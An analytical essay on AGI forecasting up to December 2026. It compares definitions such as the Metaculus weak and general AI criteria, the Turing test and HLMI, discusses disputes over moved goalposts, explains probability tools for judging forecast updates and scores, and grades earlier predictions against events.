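By this count, a typical successful run took nearly 200 hours, about twice the limit. It took even longer if the researchers counted only every fourth frame, as some in this field do. Some runs may have finished within the limit, but the program only explores games and could not take the SAT.

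General-purpose models have also begun to finish long video games. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster grades her own predictions, says that Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play. In June, Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. These results suggest that a general model might pass the test, but they don't show that one can, because Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, while Pokémon waits for the player to think.

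Mollick's count of three passes is less impressive because each came from a different model, and a single system must pass all four tests. A newer model could probably pass both written tests, so the single-system rule matters most for the game. The system must also be integrated enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it sees while playing.

One forum user pointed out a loophole. Someone could further train an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network, so it would satisfy the rule even if the extra training had made it worse at everything else.

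Metaculus still listed the question as open in late October 2026, most likely because nobody had shown a general system exploring all 24 rooms within the time limit. Doubts about the Turing test may have contributed. Laboratories also have little to gain from mastering an old Atari game to settle a question on a forecasting site, so an existing system may have been able to pass everything without anyone trying, as David Johnston had feared in 2022.

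### Two stricter standards

The general AI question drops the video game and makes other demands. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, lists them:

- a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favor the humans
- assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, by a robot under the system's control
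- at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of questions collected by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and others
- at least 90% of interview-level programming problems right with a single answer to each

A single system must again do every task, but the tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". The Turing test lasts 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's. The robotics requirement matters most for comparing forecasts, because an AI that could do all the world's office work would still fail if it could not build the car. Someone who thinks of AGI as purely intellectual should expect it to arrive before a system meets this question's criteria.

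The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of its author and two AI experts. The official date is the day someone first described the successful system in public, even if the judges decide much later, so a forecaster can reasonably put some probability on past dates. If the weak question works the same way, this may help explain why, in October 2026, a quarter of its probability was on past dates. Metaculus listed the general question as open then, too.

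Samotsvety's forecasters used an adversarial Turing test with much stronger human opponents, who answer questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of its opponents.

A machine may have to hide its knowledge to pass an ordinary Turing test. Jones and Bergen's judges were especially accurate when they based their verdict on something a participant didn't know, since a person is ignorant of many things that a language model knows. If the humans being judged can consult experts, they can answer almost anything, so wide knowledge no longer reveals which participant is the machine.

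Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable, so it told its forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit". That avoids absurd results, but people could later disagree about whether the forecast came true.

### Every task and every occupation

Two definitions that seem to describe the same event can produce very different dates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about both HLMI, which covers every task, and "full automation of labor", which requires that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, they told researchers to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

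| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should then be feasible no later than HLMI, which means that for any year *t*

P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The answers break this rule because they imply a 50% chance for every task by 2047, but not for every occupation until 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

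Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest a framing effect, in which people answer differently depending on how the same thing is presented. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon or another specific, difficult job may have made full automation seem further off than the abstract phrase "every task" did.

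The task question also included an instruction to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question did not. This could account for some of the gap, but probably not all 69 years of it.

A third method gave a result closer to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. At the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The extrapolation assumes steady progress and treats each area separately, so it only modestly supports the earlier date.

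Forum members could use the same survey to argue that experts expected human-level AI fairly soon, by quoting 2047, or that they did not, by quoting 2116. The 69-year gap between these dates is larger than any change in forecasts that people attributed to ChatGPT.

### Grading "AGI by 2025"

If a forum user wrote "AGI by 2025" in 2022 and said nothing more, even the deadline is unclear, because "by 2025" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. In the table, the deadline for such a forecast is 31 December 2025.

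| What the user meant by AGI | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that ordinary people cannot tell from a person in a short typed conversation | Right | Jones and Bergen published GPT-4.5's pass in March 2025 |
| A system that passes the four Metaculus tests | Wrong, on present evidence | The question was open in late October 2025, with a median of October 2027, and still open a year later |
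| HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Wrong | In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI was far from organising a 100-guest wedding by itself |

The first definition has a long history, though it may seem too easy. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a very general measure of intelligence, because conversation can cover almost any subject. The third is so demanding that failure at one ordinary task, such as planning a wedding, is enough to show that AI had not met it. A company that could automate wedding planning would have had an obvious reason to sell the service, so the lack of such a service is good evidence that the technology was not ready.

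If the user had meant that the president of a leading laboratory would say he believed his company had reached AGI, the prediction would have come true about eight months late. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Some people tried to settle the meaning in advance. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, another play-money market, opened when the Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the one-system rule. But the market's rules required "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had arrived, and another user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. The first user was effectively considering a prediction about a video game, while the second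 was considering one about what people in the industry would be willing to say.

### Who moved the goalposts

Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics set a test for AI, then decide the test never mattered once a machine passes it. The complaint came up again after Astra's release. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

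*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, partly sided with both Huang and Marcus. It considered Huang's statement closer to marketing than measurement. It also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write one definition of AGI but then relied on ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thought several of those requirements were closer to superintelligence.

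The bet's tasks came from bets Marcus had proposed in 2023 and 2024, according to the terms he published, so he had not invented those requirements in response to Astra. He and his opponent left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which made the bet easier for AI to win. It is fairer to criticize Marcus for having two definitions, because he can always judge a new system by the harder one.

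Critics also raise some objections to a test long before a machine passes it. Jones and Bergen cite critics who argued in 1964 and 1995 that the Turing test might be too easy because human judges make mistakes. A sceptic who was unimpressed by GPT-4.5 for that reason had not changed position.

ARC Prize, which makes reasoning tests for AI, is a more complicated case because it introduces a harder test whenever models get close to solving the last one. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and repeats its statement from the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

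ARC Prize had also expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. In the more favourable setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong, changed its tests and kept its definition. That is reasonable as long as the definition itself implies something people can check.

Sceptics can have a good reason for replacing a test. Planned Obsolescence notes that forecasters choose milestones partly because they are easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. For example, a correct answer to an SAT question is much easier to define than good judgement in a job. AI will therefore tend to pass tests before it has the broader ability they are supposed to represent. This defence is weak when a sceptic never says in advance what would count as AGI, because then no achievement could prove the sceptic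 wrong.

The opposite complaint is that enthusiasts lower the standard. Huang gave no definition, and his company sells the chips that AI runs on. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. Forrester had published its definition 13 months earlier, so it cannot have chosen the standard to suit Astra. But its first stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is a strange use of "general". By Forrester's own assessment, Astra only just met the thresholds for two of three required abilities, and what the model learned disappeared at the end of each session.

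Forrester also wrote that this had happened "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible". It had forecast the first stage for 2026 to 2030, and some people on LessWrong had expected AGI sooner.

Enthusiasts can also make a forecast sound more dramatic by repeating the headline without the criteria. The web address of the weak question on Metaculus contains "artificial general intelligence", although the question's title is about "weakly general AI". In spring 2023, The Decoder reported in a headline that Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026", but the forecast was for a system that could pass four tests. A reader could easily have taken the headline to mean a machine able to do most human jobs.

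Some forecasters may have made the same mistake. Nobody knows how many read the criteria before entering a date, and those who answered the title alone were forecasting a different event. Their answers could have moved the median in either direction. Forecasters who had the usual sense of AGI in mind should have given later dates, because it is much harder to achieve than passing the SAT or Winograd test. But they would also have missed the requirement to explore 24 rooms of an Atari game, the only test that no system had passed by Mollick's count, and this could have made their dates earlier.

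Planned Obsolescence shows one way to handle a prediction that turns out to be poorly worded. In January 2026, its author gave about a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. She called the result ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics. Readers could see both verdicts and decide for themselves, which they can't do with a prediction as vague as "AGI by 2025".

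## How to test whether a change in forecasts was reasonable

Some tests from probability theory can help people judge whether forecasters were right to change their minds in 2022 and 2023, even before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. They check whether a series of forecasts is consistent with itself, and whether a new forecast has done better than the old one so far. Clear criteria let people grade a forecast once its deadline passes, but the grade doesn't show whether the change was reasonable, because a lucky guess can be more accurate than a careful forecast on any single event.

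### Conservation of expected evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave a name to a basic rule about changing one's mind. The probability that someone gives a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If H is the claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

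where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has turned up.

Suppose a forecaster in December 2022 gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and is 80% sure that GPT-4 will be impressive. If an impressive GPT-4 would raise the forecast to 45%, a disappointing one must lower it to 20%, because 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40. A forecaster who would move to 45% if GPT-4 is impressive but stay at 40% if it isn't is inconsistent. Weighted by their probabilities, those two forecasts average 44%, so the current forecast should already be 44%.

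Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch trials worked. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, since witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. A forum member would make the same mistake by treating a spectacular release as a sign that AGI was close and silence from OpenAI as a sign that the company was hiding it.

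The rule allows a long run of changes in one direction, although people often think it doesn't. Yudkowsky himself has written that a good reasoner's beliefs should follow a "random epistemic walk", and that other people's slow, predictable updates show poor reasoning. Lewis (2023) disagrees in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. He argues that only the average expected change has to be zero, so many small rises can balance a rare large fall. He imagines a forecaster who gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election in early 2022. Good news for Macron might raise this to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%, which still averages 60% if good news is twice as likely. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should expect most of the news to be good.

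The "No Buffer" post describes its author's worry that all their updates had gone the same way. By Lewis's argument, this was at most weak evidence of a mistake. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applies the same reasoning to fear of AI. Suppose someone expects a catastrophe unless researchers first learn to control AI. Each year without a solution makes that person slightly more worried, and a solution would make them much less worried, so a slow rise in worry can be reasonable.

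A commenter on that post described how a steady trend can be a mistake. People may count each acquaintance's new belief as fresh evidence when the acquaintances all heard the same argument, as may have happened among some LessWrong users who shared sources. This makes people too confident, and the right correction is to go part of the way back. Jumping ahead to where the trend seems to lead would make the error worse.

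### The straight lines of March 2023

Gabe M, a commenter under Leong's post, fitted two straight lines to the forecast dates for general AI and extended each to the point where the forecast date was the same as the day the forecast was made. The first line used every forecast. The forecast date moved earlier by 5.5 years per year, and the line reached that point on 9 October 2025. The second line used only forecasts from 2022 onwards, which moved earlier by 16 years per year, and reached it on Halloween 2023.

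The arithmetic is simple. If the line gives the date D at time t and falls by s years per year, it meets the calendar at

t + (D − t) / (s + 1)

The steeper line gave a forecast date of about 2033.5 in late March 2023 (2023.2), which was 10.3 years away. That gap was closing at 17 years per year, so the line reached the current date at 2023.2 + 10.3/17 = 2023.8, the end of October 2023.

The other line did not fit the forecast at the time. Its slope and end point imply a value of late 2039 for March 2023, when Leong reported a forecast of about 2033. The writer Gwern pointed out that the forecast date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped "like a stone", so a straight line couldn't fit it.

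Another commenter, dsj, objected that the choice of curve can decide the conclusion in advance. He saw one steep drop in early 2022 and little change afterwards. The later medians don't support that reading, since the forecast moved about seven years earlier again between the end of October and March, but his objection about the choice of curve is sound. During that year the remaining wait roughly halved every six months. A curve on which the wait keeps halving fits these readings about as well as a line does, and on that curve the forecast date never reaches the current date.

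Even a perfect fit would not have been a forecast of AGI, because the data were opinions about AI, not measurements of it. Suppose the Metaculus community gave AGI by the end of 2025 a 10% chance in March 2023, and could foresee that it would give 90% two years later. By conservation of expected evidence, it should have given 90% straight away. Anyone who trusted the line therefore had to believe that the forecasters were already badly wrong, and needed to explain what the forecasters had missed. The fall in forecast dates up to March 2023 didn't provide that explanation, since it showed only that people had come to think their earlier dates were too late. Gabe M stated his assumption that people would keep updating in the same way. They did not, and the Metaculus question was still open after both dates.

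### How much movement is too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test whether people change their minds too much without knowing what evidence they saw. It uses two quantities for a yes-or-no event:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in the probability

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%, and is zero once the answer is known. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If they start at *p* and eventually learn the answer, their total movement will therefore average *p*(1 − *p*).

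In their example, a person waits to see whether two coins both land heads, which has a 25% chance at the start. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

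Here is an invented forum member's probability of AGI by the end of 2035.

| Date | Probability | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 50% | |
| December 2022 | 70% | 0.0400 |
| February 2023 | 45% | 0.0625 |
| March 2023 | 75% | 0.0900 |
| December 2023 | 50% | 0.0625 |
| Total | | 0.2550 |

This movement is slightly more than a consistent forecaster needs, on average, to go from complete uncertainty to knowing the answer. Yet this person ended the year exactly as uncertain as they began it. The pattern looks like someone who gets excited by each release and then calms down.

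A large total movement does not prove that a forecaster is inconsistent, because a consistent forecaster can also meet a run of contradictory evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a consistent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The forum member would need 34 swings of 25 percentage points to pass the proven limit, or 21 to pass the lower one.

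A single series of forecasts is even less useful for showing that someone updates too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, and if he wins, the total movement is tiny although every step was correct. A forecaster whose AGI date moves steadily earlier may be responding to evidence that arrives in the same way. So the shape of one curve can't prove that Metaculus was too slow either.

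Frequent changes are normal, too. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* makes this point about the probability that AI destroys humanity. A consistent forecaster who starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time needs, on average, 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 moves to reach certainty, or nearly five a week over ten years. Someone replied that the result depends on how evidence arrives. If the only evidence is whether the catastrophe has happened yet, and it is equally likely at any time in those ten years, the forecast changes by about a tenth of a point each week. News about AI arrives more often than that, so a forecaster who followed it closely in 2023 had reason to change their forecast often.

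The test becomes useful when it pools many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions that start near 50%. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market showed almost no excess movement after they removed very rapid changes. If forum members resembled those forecasters, they probably overreacted somewhat as individuals, though a 20% excess is much too small to call hysteria.

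People may also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, which they report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. A forum could likewise have updated too far on the Q* reports and not far enough on GPT-3, in which case those who accused it of hype and those who called it slow were both partly right.

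Metaculus's AGI questions are harder to test because they ask for a date, which has no limits like the 0 and 100% that bound a probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however wild, could be the likely result of consistent updating if the forecaster was unsure enough. A test therefore needs the forecast's variance, which under consistent updating must fall, on average, by as much as the squared movement in the expected date.

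A rough version is possible for the general AI question, whose median fell by 17.0 years before ChatGPT and by 8.7 afterwards:

17.0² + 8.7² ≈ 365 ≈ 19.1²

A consistent forecaster with a standard deviation of 19 years in spring 2022 would show this much movement, on average, by the time AGI arrived. Many forecasts were wider than that. The XPT superforecasters' 90% range, from 2035 to 2120, would correspond to a standard deviation of about 26 years on a normal curve. Someone that unsure would have made, in a single year, a little over half of the movement expected by the time AGI arrived, which is fast but not absurd. This calculation treats medians as averages and leaves out any ups and downs between the readings, which would add to the total.

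The Metaculus median can move because new members join, and it can stay level while individual forecasts swing sharply in opposite directions. A researcher would need each member's forecasts on many resolved questions to find out whether members overreacted.

### Scoring a forecast before AGI arrives

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, so accuracy has to be tested separately. This testing can begin before AGI arrives, because every forecaster can be scored each time a deadline passes.

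Suppose forecaster A gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and forecaster B gave it 10%. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better, and their logarithmic scores, where higher is better. The last column gives the odds that A's view of the subject is right rather than B's, for a reader who started with even odds.

| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Brier, A | Brier, B | Log, A | Log, B | Odds, A to B |
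|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0.36 | 0.01 | −0.92 | −0.11 | 4 to 9 |
| AGI | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.51 | −2.30 | 6 to 1 |

The reader updates the odds of A against B by multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to what happened. A gave a 40% chance that there would be no AGI, and B gave 90%. If there is no AGI, even odds become 4 to 9, and the reader's confidence in A falls from 50% to 31%. The gap between the two log scores, 0.81, is the logarithm of 9/4, so the gap and the change in odds carry the same information.

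A reader who began with odds of 3 to 1 for A, perhaps because A had better reasons, would still favour A by 4 to 3 after the deadline passed. One deadline that passes without the predicted event is evidence against an early forecast, but not enough on its own to reject it.

The same method can test a change in forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2026 a 5% chance in October 2022 and a 15% chance in March 2023. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours the newer forecast by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the older one by only 95 to 85, which is very weak evidence. A missed early deadline is therefore weak evidence against a moderate update towards early dates, and observers will need later deadlines to judge it. The "No Buffer" post moved from essentially no chance of AGI before 2029 to about 3%, so if 2028 ends without AGI, that would favour the older forecast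 by no more than 100 to 97.

Scores from several deadlines need some care. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends planning with a whole range of dates and notes that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, has a wide range. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that.

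If transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, when the current term ends, a grader should score Kokotajlo on the 72% he gave to that outcome. The grader must then rescale his remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. His chance for the next term becomes 35/72, or 49%, leaving a 51% chance that it doesn't arrive then either. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.51 gives 0.37, the chance he first gave to two terms without transformative AI. A careless grader might treat "not by 2029" and "not by 2033" as separate questions and multiply 0.72 by 0.37 to get 0.27, which penalises him twice for the same four years.

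When forecasts aren't scored, people often take credit for having been ahead of the crowd, which Lewis shows is misleading. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a bolder forecaster gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards the bold forecaster nine times out of ten, so he looks like the better judge. But his average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because he lost more on the one failure than he gained on the other nine. Someone who had an early AGI date in 2021 and watched Metaculus move towards it in 2022 may have been more perceptive than the crowd, or just more confident.

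### Why the date recedes

A consistent forecaster should usually move their predicted date for AGI later as time passes without it arriving. These delays can look like excuses, and people have long joked that AGI is always the same number of years away.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year. The chance of no AGI after *n* years is (1 − *h*)*ⁿ*, and the median wait is

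ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*)

With *h* at 10%, the median wait is 6.6 years. This wait is the same at the start of every year, so the median date moves one year later for each year that passes without AGI.

A forecaster who sees year after year pass without AGI should also begin to doubt the 10% estimate. Open Philanthropy has described a family of rules that start with a chance of success in the first trial, such as the first year of serious effort, and lower it after each failure. The number of "virtual successes" controls how much weight the starting estimate has. With a starting chance of 10% and one virtual success, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(10 + *n*), or about 7% after four failed years. The table applies both methods from 2023, assuming that AGI has not arrived by the date in each row.

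| At the start of | Fixed 10% a year: median | Fixed 10% a year: chance of AGI by the end of 2029 | Falling yearly chance: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | mid-2029 | 52% | start of 2032 |
| 2025 | mid-2031 | 41% | start of 2036 |
| 2027 | mid-2033 | 27% | start of 2040 |

The forecaster who learns from failure postpones the median date by two years for every year that passes without AGI. This forecaster and the one who assumes a fixed 10% chance each year are both consistent. At the start of 2023, the forecaster with the fixed 10% gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and can expect that this chance will probably be lower a year later. There is a 10% chance that AGI arrives during 2023, which would raise the figure to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 47%. The weighted average is 52%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. That rule applies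 to probabilities, not to median dates, which can drift.

Between spring 2023 and October 2026, the Metaculus date for general AI moved 11 months earlier, and the date for weak AGI moved 20 months later. If forecasters had assumed a fixed yearly chance of arrival, both dates would have moved three and a half years later, about twice as far as the weak AGI date did. News of progress probably explains much of the difference. Part of it may have arisen without any news, because the date recedes more slowly for people who expect the yearly chance to rise. New members may also account for some of it.

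Individual forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* collects repeated forecasts by well-known people and finds that most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland then moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The compiler had to guess some of the ranges, but this pattern would be unlikely if forecasters only ever became more excited.

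Forecast dates that keep moving later become suspicious when the forecaster keeps giving high probabilities. With a fixed 10% chance of AGI each year, there was a 66% chance of four years passing without it, so that outcome doesn't discredit the forecast. But someone who announced every January for five years that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving that year would have implied only a 1 in 32 chance of it not arriving in any of them.

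### Unfair ways to grade

Predictions that AGI will arrive soon are the first to fail. By December 2026 anyone could check a claim that AGI would exist by 2025, but a claim that it will not exist before 2060 can't be confirmed until 2060. Until AGI arrives, the only predictions that can have failed are those that were too early, and the ones that were too late will fail when it does. The errors in a list of failed predictions therefore depend mostly on when the list was written. A fairer method is to score everyone who gave a probability for the same deadline, including the people who gave 5%.

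Selecting bold claims also distorts the record of good forecasters. If someone gives 100 unrelated events a 10% chance each and is well calibrated, about ten will happen. An admirer who quotes only those ten, or a critic who quotes only from the other 90, will mislead readers.

Another common error is to count a forecast as wrong because its median date passed before the event happened. A well-calibrated forecaster's median comes too early half the time. Even a long list of such misses may be weak evidence against a forecaster if they all concern the arrival of AGI. Including separate forecasts for weak AGI, general AI and transformative AI adds little information, because whatever delays one of these will probably delay the others.

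Journalists made this kind of mistake with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, the forecasters complain that the Guardian and other newspapers implied the group had been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. The newspapers also compared the scenario's old date, which was the mode, or single most likely year, with a newer median. The mode can be much earlier than the median. If AGI hasn't arrived yet and has a fixed 10% chance of arriving each year, the most likely year is always the next one, even though there is a 90% chance that it won't arrive then. A forum member asked to name one year could honestly have given either the mode or the median.

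### Benchmarks that change

Since AGI provides only one outcome to check forecasts against, many people judge forecasts by AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Sarma and colleagues warn that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark's scale within two years of its release. Researchers then replace it, so anyone who wants a long trend has to join scores from the old benchmark to scores from the new one.

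Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence for such trends up to 12 August 2026. He had set out to forecast AI milestones but found the data inadequate. A natural forecast would relate the computing power used to train a system to the length of task it can handle, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in his sample had figures for both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, had no estimate of training computation, and none of the 35 downloadable systems had a measured task length.

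The task lengths came from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR has revised its test, and Costa compared the results of seven systems on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every score by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, a system that scored twice as high as another on the old test typically scored 2^1.206, or 2.3, times as high on the new one. If task lengths doubled every seven months on the old test, they would double every 5.8 months on the new one for the same systems, and a forecaster who didn't notice the switch would predict AGI sooner for no good reason.

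With only seven systems, Costa's 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.02 to 1.39, so the true distortion could be negligible or almost twice the estimate. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems.

The evidence also depended heavily on METR's programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit, or 73%. By a standard index of concentration, the audit had the equivalent of 1.85 equally large sources. Any flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results similarly, so they can't confirm one another. Different benchmarks may share flaws as well. Lewis notes in *General capability* that AI progress seemed to speed up in 2024 on both METR's measure and an Epoch AI index, and that a common fault in measurement might explain both.

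Costa chose the systems himself and used only public information, so his percentages describe his sample, and the laboratories probably have much fuller records. He does not conclude that people should stop forecasting. He asks that anyone who gives a date should state:

- what exactly they are predicting
- which version of a benchmark they used, and how they linked it to earlier ones
- which model they tested, with what tools and how much computing power
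- which observations support the trend, and what is missing
- how far their sources depend on one another
- how they will score the forecast, fixed in advance

A post that said only "AGI by 2025" gave no criteria for judging the forecast and no reasons for it. Metaculus had better criteria and scoring, but its users could enter a date without giving reasons, so the site's record leaves out most of the evidence that persuaded them.

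## How the predictions compare with events to December 2026

By early December 2026, the deadlines for the boldest predictions of 2023 had passed or were weeks away. Most people who had expected AGI by then were wrong. Forecasts of AI's performance in mathematics and programming were more often too low, even when they came from AI researchers or forecasters with excellent records.

### Early claims that have come due

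Jessica Taylor compiled *2023 in AI predictions*. When she sees someone make a prediction about AI, she sets an email reminder for the date it falls due. The table shows the main claims on her list that were due by the end of 2026. The table also includes a 2023 prediction by David Shapiro, a YouTube commentator, that AGI would arrive by September 2024.

| Who | Prediction made in 2023 | Due | Result |
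|---|---|---|---|
| "the gears to ascension", a LessWrong user | The hard part of controlling AI will "hit us like a train", along with breakthroughs built on a weak AGI | March 2024 | Wrong |
| David Shapiro | AGI | September 2024 | Wrong |
| John Pressman (80% sure) | Most parties will see the problem of controlling AI as largely solved or on the way to it | October 2024 | Wrong |
| Siqi Chen, an entrepreneur | "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant" | November 2026 | Wrong |
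| Elon Musk | AI that can write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, or discover new physics, or invent new technology | November 2026 | Disputable |
| Jai Bhavnani | AIs will find ways to exploit over 90% of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency | December 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |

Pressman and the gears to ascension conceded they had been wrong. The gears to ascension then guessed the events would take another one to four years.

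Chen's prediction is easy to grade because he allowed for only two outcomes. Events have been closer to a third that he left out, in which AI improves a great deal while most people's lives go on much as before.

Musk's prediction is harder to judge because he joined its parts with "or", so one success would be enough. People are unlikely to agree on whether a novel is as good as Rowling's. The best evidence for him comes from mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September 2026 AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, although formal validation could take several years. The problem is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A generous grader could count the result as a discovery in physics, but a strict one would not, because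 physicists have used the equations since the nineteenth century and the discovery was about their mathematics.

Shapiro replaced his missed date with a later one for a more extreme event. Taylor's follow-up list, *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes him as writing "ASI by 2026 or 2027 confirmed". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) should be harder to build than AGI. The word "confirmed" expresses certainty, although missing a deadline should have made him less sure of early dates.

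In that list Taylor also graded 12 predictions about 2025 that people had made between 2023 and 2025. She judged one correct, one partly correct, and the other ten false, mostly false or probably false. Nine of those ten had expected too much of AI. One person thought that Manus, an AI agent, would be able to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score by then was about 37%. Gary Marcus made the correct prediction, which was that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet about AGI.

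These results can't be used to estimate how often forum members were wrong. Taylor picked predictions she happened to see, mostly on Twitter, and she notes that people who make striking near-term claims tend to expect a lot from AI. One reader objected that her 2023 list leaned towards short timelines. The reader knew of several distinguished experts who put the chance of AGI by 2027 below 1%, and argued that such a forecast is as specific as any forecast of early AGI and would be badly wrong if AGI did arrive by then.

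### Late claims on the same lists

After readers objected, Taylor added some forecasts with long timelines, though few can be graded yet. Asked when AI would surpass people at almost all tasks, Robin Hanson answered "Centuries". Brian Chau gave AGI less than a 5% chance by 2043, which nobody can check for a long time. He also wrote that AI progress was slowing down or close to it. This was wrong, because progress on an index of AI abilities sped up in 2024 and, by Todd's account, stayed on the faster trend.

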